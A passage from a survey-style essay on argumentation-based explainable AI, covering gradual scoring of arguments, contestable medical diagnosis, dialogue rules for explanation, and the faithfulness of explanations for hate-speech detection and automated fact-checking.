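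Accepting or rejecting an argument outright also hides how close the decision was. Gradual methods give each argument a score between 0 and 1 instead. With one of them, the h-categorizer, an argument that nothing attacks scores 1, and any other argument scores 1 divided by (1 + the sum of its attackers' scores). For the original framework, with its one-way attack, the results are:

| Findings in dispute | Anaemia | Leukaemia | Anaemia's score | Leukaemia's score |
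|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Rejected | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| One | Accepted | Rejected | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Both | Rejected | Accepted | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The two methods disagree when both findings are in dispute. The h-categorizer still ranks anaemia above leukaemia, because an argument under attack keeps part of its strength. So the choice of method can determine the diagnosis, and a doctor would need to know which one the system used.

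*Interpretability of Gradual Semantics in Abstract Argumentation* (Delobelle and Villata, 2019) uses such scores to measure how much one argument matters to another. The impact of an unattacked argument is the target's current score minus the score the target would have without that argument. Removing the finding of missing blasts lowers the score for anaemia from 0.75 to 0.67, an impact of about 0.08. The panagglutinin has the same impact. Removing both lowers the score to 0.50, so their joint impact is 0.25, more than the sum of their separate impacts. Each finding partly makes up for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understates how much the diagnosis depends on them.

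When the argument does have attackers, Delobelle and Villata first remove them to measure it at full strength. They then compare the target's score with and without the argument. Anaemia scores 0.50 when leukaemia attacks it unopposed and 1 when leukaemia is absent, so the impact of leukaemia is −0.50. They suggest that people defending a position should find and attack the argument with the most negative impact on it, as the AI does in its last move.

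They also prove that another method, the counting semantics, is "balanced", meaning that separate impacts add up to the joint one. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) refined their measure and added one based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit for a joint result. The 2019 measure covers attacks but not support. In this example, the two findings get the same impact only because they occupy the same place in the framework. The calculation does not include how reliable a blood film is compared with an antibody test.

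### Contesting the diagnosis

The doctor in the six moves can ask and object, but the AI has the last word and its diagnosis never changes. She needs more than that to contest a decision. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) set out four requirements in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, a position paper from Francesca Toni's group at Imperial College London. The system must explain itself, the person must have grounds for objecting, the two must be able to interact, and the system must be able to correct whatever the person successfully challenges. They call this last ability redress and point out that explainable AI usually doesn't require it.

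Toni (2024), in *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI*, uses a mortgage application to illustrate the difference between asking for information and contesting a decision. An applicant asks why the bank's system turned her down and learns that it would have approved her if she had taken no career breaks. She then contests the decision by replying that her breaks were maternity leave and asking whether the system is biased.

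Leofante and colleagues distinguish between contesting an output, the reasoning behind it and the whole model. The doctor might say that the woman doesn't have anaemia, that the AI gives too much weight to the missing blasts, or that its developers trained it on the wrong patients. The doctor can reject the output without an explanation from the AI, but she has to see the reasoning to contest it. The explanation must be faithful, or she may refute an argument that played no part in the decision.

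Villata talks about interactive explanation and user feedback, but the word "contestable" appears in neither her Toulouse slides nor the 2024 paper on dialogue. Toni's group and the earlier researchers they cite, some of whom were writing about it by 2017, deserve the credit for developing the idea of contestable AI. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation also gives people a right to contest certain decisions based solely on automated processing, though a diagnosis that a doctor makes with an AI's help doesn't obviously qualify.

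Redress is easy in the anaemia example because adding an objection and recomputing the framework can change the result. But this works only if the system bases its diagnosis on the framework. If a neural network makes the diagnosis and another program writes the arguments, the doctor can win the argument without changing the diagnosis. Toni notes that retraining a model is costly and sometimes impossible without access to its code. Her group has tried disabling suspect features inside a classifier, which reduced gender bias in one that labelled biographies as those of surgeons or nurses.

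### Two sets of rules for the conversation

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) describes an exchange between a human and a machine that start with private arguments and different views. They take turns revealing attacks and supports, and each decides how much weight to give what the other reveals. The exchange resolves the conflict if they end with the same view.

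Rago and colleagues tested this in simulations with 1,000 runs per setting and no real people. When the machine gave the simulated human's arguments no weight, the two resolved 19% of their conflicts. When it gave those arguments full weight, they resolved 56%, but the machine's original view prevailed in only 20% of those. So agreement became more common mainly because the machine changed its view. The simulation doesn't measure whether the view they agreed on was correct.

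*Explanation–Question–Response dialogue* (Castagna, McBurney and Parsons, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the explainer. The explainer states a position, and the questioner has to question or deny it. The explainer must answer every challenge to win, while the questioner needs only one that the explainer has to concede. If they reject each other's last arguments, they draw. The authors prove that the explainer can win or draw exactly when the initial argument belongs to a group of arguments that can be accepted together in Dung's sense.

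These rules suit the doctor better than Walton's because she can move from asking to objecting without starting a different type of dialogue. She also doesn't have to prove leukaemia to defeat the case for anaemia. Castagna and colleagues also claim that an explainer who wins has transferred understanding, but their argument is weak. It relies on the two sides having agreed beforehand on a common language and picture of the world. Such agreement doesn't show that the questioner can now reason about similar cases, which is how Bodlović and colleagues define understanding. Castagna and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

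### When the AI is the better diagnostician

All of this assumes that a doctor's objections tend to improve the diagnosis, which is doubtful if the AI is much better at diagnosis than she is. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

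If the AI and the doctor make their mistakes independently, then on the hard cases the AI would be wrong and the doctor right roughly 6% of the time, while the AI would be right and the doctor wrong roughly 53% of the time. If she overruled it whenever they disagreed, she would do far more harm than good. To correct as many errors as she introduced, she would have to be nearly nine times as likely to overrule the AI when they disagree and she is right as when they disagree and it is right.

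The comparison is limited because hospitals would often send such cases to specialists, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. But the gap is large, and defending contestability on the assumption that doctors will remain better at diagnosis than AI would be unwise. The result also does not make argument useless, since MAI-DxO itself works by simulating a panel of clinical experts, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

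The best reply is that the system was still wrong in about one in six hard cases, and the doctor needs some way to tell which ones. Bodlović and colleagues point out that if she and the AI disagree, she has to know whether it took her evidence into account before she can judge which diagnosis to abandon.

Berman (2024), in *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, suggests that reasons could help people check whether the general rule behind a prediction is sensible and whether it applies to the case in front of them. In his demonstration, a program uses the music someone listens to as the basis for guessing whether they are introverted. Its reason may be that people who like high-energy music are more often introverted. A user who knows the particular songs can decide that the rule doesn't fit this listener.

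Berman admits he has no evidence that this improves decisions. He cites earlier studies in which explanations made people rely on AI too much or had no effect on their accuracy. His program also uses a simple statistical model whose rules he can read directly, which he can't do with a neural network.

The doctor's objections are most likely to help when she has information about the patient that the AI lacks. Rago and colleagues' simulated machine gives the same weight to everything the human tells it. A diagnostic AI could instead give more weight to the doctor's reports about the patient than to her diagnosis. In the anaemia example, she tells the AI that the blood film was poor and that the antibody test used someone else's blood, without claiming greater expertise in leukaemia.

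## Explaining automated verdicts on hate speech and false news

People who get an unexplained verdict on a message or a news story usually have less to go on than a doctor who gets an unexplained diagnosis, because the doctor can still examine the patient. A moderator who sees only the label "hateful" has to guess what triggered it before deciding whether to remove the message. The person who wrote the message doesn't know what to change or dispute. A reader who sees "half true" next to a politician's claim doesn't learn which part is true.

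The problem is worst when the hatred is implied. If a message contains a slur, readers can usually see why it was labelled hateful. But if someone writes that a street was clean until certain neighbours arrived, every word is ordinary, and readers have to infer the insult that these neighbours are dirty. *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023), which Cabrio and Villata co-wrote, gives circumlocution, metaphor and sarcasm as typical forms. The neural networks tested in the study detected explicit hate speech but failed to detect the implicit and subtle kinds. Classifiers are therefore least reliable on the messages whose labels are hardest for readers to check.

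One remedy is to spell out the implied meaning. *Latent Hatred* (2021) describes models that take an implicitly hateful tweet and generate text stating whom it targets and what it implies. This could help moderators judge how serious a flagged message is. It could also show users the implied meaning before they post, which might lead them to reconsider. Instagram already did something similar by asking users if they really wanted to post comments it had flagged as offensive.

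### Explaining implied hatred

In 2024, Villata published *Unveiling the Hate* with Greta Damo, Nicolás Benjamín Ocampo and Cabrio. According to its subtitle, the paper aims to generate "faithful and plausible explanations" for the detection of implicit and subtle hate speech. Faithfulness and plausibility are separate goals, and researchers measure them differently.

To measure plausibility, they compare the explanation with human judgment, either by asking people to rate it or by counting how many of the words it cites were also marked by human annotators. To measure faithfulness, they experiment on the classifier. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a benchmark for hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, uses two common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let p(x) be the probability the classifier gives its label for the message x, and let r be the words cited in the explanation. Then:

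- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the explanation is faithful, deleting the words it cites should greatly lower the classifier's probability, and keeping only those words should barely change it. Suppose a classifier gives the message about the street a 0.90 probability of being hateful, and the explanation cites "clean until". If the probability is still 0.88 without those words, the drop, called comprehensiveness, is only 0.02. The explanation may describe the insult perfectly, but the classifier probably relied on something else, perhaps just the neighbours' nationality.

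These measures work for explanations that point to words. If an explanation argues that the message implies the neighbours are dirty, it points to a meaning, which can't be deleted from the text as a word can. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, partly avoid this problem by testing the passages that an explanation quotes. They also check whether the explanation states a clear conclusion, identifies the protected group and is logically consistent.

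Damo, Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata also built PEACE, a web tool for moderators and researchers. It received ECAI's Outstanding Demo Award in 2024. The user types in a message and sees a label, the classifier's confidence and a short explanation. Other screens chart the groups targeted by messages in existing datasets, and generate reworded versions of implicitly hateful messages as extra training data.

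The label comes from a version of the language model BERT trained on implicit hate speech, according to Ocampo's *peace_bert*. In the current version of the tool, described in *PEACE 2.0* (Damo, Petiot and colleagues, 2026), a separate language model receives the message, BERT's label and the probability, and writes a justification. It gets no information about which words influenced BERT. If BERT wrongly flags a complaint about litter, the second model still has to explain why the complaint is hateful. The group's diagnosis pipeline had the same weakness, because it generated arguments for whichever answer someone entered as correct.

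The new version can also search 32,792 documents from the United Nations and the European Union for supporting evidence. It picks the three passages most similar to the message and gives the second model a summary of them. Three annotators rated 100 explanations from 1 to 5. For implicit hate speech, the evidence raised the average rating for informativeness from 2.72 to 4.64 and for persuasiveness from 3.86 to 4.72.

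These are large gains in plausibility. Damo and colleagues also report "faithfulness" scores of 0.56 and 0.57, but these measure how similar the explanation is to the retrieved passages. BERT never received those passages as input, so adding them improves the argument but moves it further from whatever produced the label. The test messages were all hateful, so the results don't show how convincing the tool would be about a message that BERT had wrongly flagged.

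### From evidence to a verdict

A fact-check depends on evidence that others can look up, which provides more material for an argument. In *When automated fact-checking meets argumentation*, Wang, Cabrio and Villata (2024) start with claims that the US fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Each claim comes with a short justification from the fact-checkers, stripped of phrases that give away the rating. They reviewed 3,934 of these texts and kept 2,832. Most of the texts they dropped, 1,005 in all, had justifications too thin to settle the claim.

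They then marked the claims, premises and relations by hand. Because so many political claims are half-truths, they added partial support and partial attack to the usual two relations. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on the claims and premises and 0.61 on the relations.

One of the claims is that Obama calls the threat from Iran "tiny" when it is anything but. The fact-checkers first grant that people could debate whether Obama played down the threat, a point the annotators leave unmarked. They then give two premises. The first, that Obama never called the threat "tiny" or "insignificant", attacks the claim. The second, that he only called it tiny compared with the threat the Soviet Union once posed, partially supports the claim, because he did use the word, though not in the sense alleged. The verdict is "false". When the researchers gave GPT-3 the original justification and worked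 examples of other claims, it identified the same two premises and the same relations.

Dung's framework could only accept or reject the claim, but PolitiFact has six ratings. Wang and colleagues therefore had a model learn which combinations of relations correspond to which ratings. The relations can be hard to tell apart. The researchers call the second premise partial support in their text and partial attack in their diagram, and both readings are defensible.

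They used the relations in two ways. In joint learning, they trained a neural network on the ratings and the relations at the same time, so that what it learns about one can help with the other. In prompting, they gave GPT-3 a set of 20 examples for each rating, followed by a new claim. The table gives the F1 scores on the test claims, both for all six ratings and for a simpler choice between two.

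| Method | Two ratings | Six ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based statistical model | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Neural network with background knowledge | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| The same network, also learning relations | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, ordinary examples | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3, relations shown in the examples only | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3, relations also shown for the new claim | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The relations help, and the partial ones matter most for half-truths. When the researchers merged partial support and attack with full support and attack, the best score on six ratings fell from 0.42 to 0.33. Learning to tell claims from premises didn't help. A score of 0.42 is still far too low to publish verdicts unchecked. GPT-3 is several generations old, and a current model may benefit less from the annotations.

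The system makes some errors because it treats each premise separately. It rated as false the true claim that Donald Trump had changed his mind on abortion. The evidence was that he called himself pro-choice in 2000 and pro-life by 2011, and later favoured some exceptions, but none of these statements shows a change of mind on its own.

Some of the gains remain when software extracts the relations. On 8,902 other PolitiFact claims, joint learning raised the score from 0.74 to 0.78 when claims were sorted into two ratings, but only from 0.43 to 0.44 with six. The gains were larger on a dataset of headlines and articles (0.84 to 0.89) and one of claims about COVID-19 (0.63 to 0.69), though joint learning scored slightly below specialised systems on both.

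All of this depends on a fact-checker having already found the evidence and written it up, which can take hours or days. The same three researchers addressed this problem in *Argument-structured Justification Generation for Explainable Fact-checking*, also from 2024. Their system searches a large collection of documents, and a language model turns the results into a summary with a fixed structure. The summary gives the claim, then the statements that attack or support it. A separate classifier uses the summary to determine the verdict.

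To keep the language model from inventing relations, the researchers trained another program to score how strongly a text attacks or supports a claim. During training, they penalised the language model when its summary scored differently from the reference summary. In an experiment on summarising existing fact-checks, this cut the average number of relations from seven to three, close to the 2.5 that human annotators found. The classifier's F1 score on half-true claims was 0.41 with these summaries, compared with 0.30 for an earlier summariser and 0.36 for the human-written text.

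When the system had to find its own evidence, it beat JustiLM, the best previous system, by 0.08 in F1. In a check of 38 of its summaries, the verdict was wrong 65% of the time when every relation was wrong, and 25% of the time when at least one was right. The sample is small, but it suggests that the arguments affect the verdict. The summaries that led to the best verdicts also shared the least wording with human-written ones, so resemblance to a human explanation is a poor test of a justification's quality.

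### Convincing without being faithful

The main objection to explanations in ordinary language is that a fluent argument can convince people without reporting what produced the label. *Exploring the Potential and Perils of GPT-3 in Moderating Hate Speech* (2023) found that people rated GPT-3's explanations as fluent, informative, logical and persuasive, but that the persuasiveness could lead them to misjudge whether the content was hateful. High ratings like those for PEACE 2.0 therefore don't rule out that the explanations make moderators worse at their job.

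More recent work suggests that language models are not good at giving faithful explanations either. Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, found that explanations from language models were less faithful than those from LIME and a similar method, SHAP. This isn't very surprising, because both methods test the classifier, while a language model can just write something that sounds sensible.

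*Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) is closer to Villata's approach. It treats an explanation of why a text is toxic as an argument for a position, and draws on the work of Ralph Johnson, the philosopher she cites. The models gave some inconsistent and even nonsensical responses when questioned in several stages about their reasons. The study measures how closely a model's reasoning matches that of an ideally rational person, so it can't show what happened inside the model. But inconsistent reasons are unlikely to explain well how the model reached its verdict.

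LIME and SHAP are least helpful when the hatred is implied. They might reveal that a classifier reacted to "clean" and "arrived", but a list of ordinary words doesn't explain the insult, so the moderator has to work out the meaning. The more readable method is less faithful and may hide what the classifier did. *X-MuTeST* merges the words a language model picks with those that affect the classifier's probabilities. Showing the two sets separately would be more useful, since a moderator could then see when the stated reason doesn't match the classifier's behaviour.

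Villata's group meets the objection to very different degrees. In PEACE 2.0, a separate model writes the explanation after the label has been assigned, so there is little reason to expect the explanation to be faithful. In the fact-checking experiment, GPT-3 gives both the rating and the reasons, but it is prompted to give the rating first. Since a language model writes its output in order, the reasons can't have produced the rating. Wang and colleagues add in a footnote that leaving out the reasons made no difference to performance.

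Their summarising system comes closest because its classifier takes the argument as input, so the argument is at least part of what produces the verdict. Anyone with access to the system could delete a premise and see whether the verdict changes, which would also give people a practical way to contest it. The classifier might still be responding to the summary's style or a politician's name, and the researchers don't report testing for that.

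A good reply to the objection is that people can check a justification on its merits even if it isn't faithful. If a system's justification for rating the claim about Iran false is that Obama was comparing Iran with the Soviet Union, a reader can look up the speech. If he was, that is a sound reason to doubt the claim, whatever happened inside the network. We judge human fact-checkers in much the same way, by the evidence in their articles and not by what first made them suspicious.

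This reply works better for false news than for hate speech. No document settles what the remark about the clean street implies, and an explanation that suggests an insult may lead the moderator to see one. A structured explanation might help, because a moderator can quickly reject one that names the wrong target or quotes words that aren't in the message. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations made professional moderators faster, though this is useful only if their decisions remain sound.

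Checking verdicts on their merits also means looking at them one at a time. Suppose a classifier flags messages mainly because they mention a particular religion. Many of those messages will be hateful, and a language model can write a sound justification for flagging each hateful one. A moderator who reads only those justifications would have no reason to suspect the classifier. The moderator could detect its bias by looking at the innocent messages it flags or by testing which words change its labels, and that test requires a faithful explanation.
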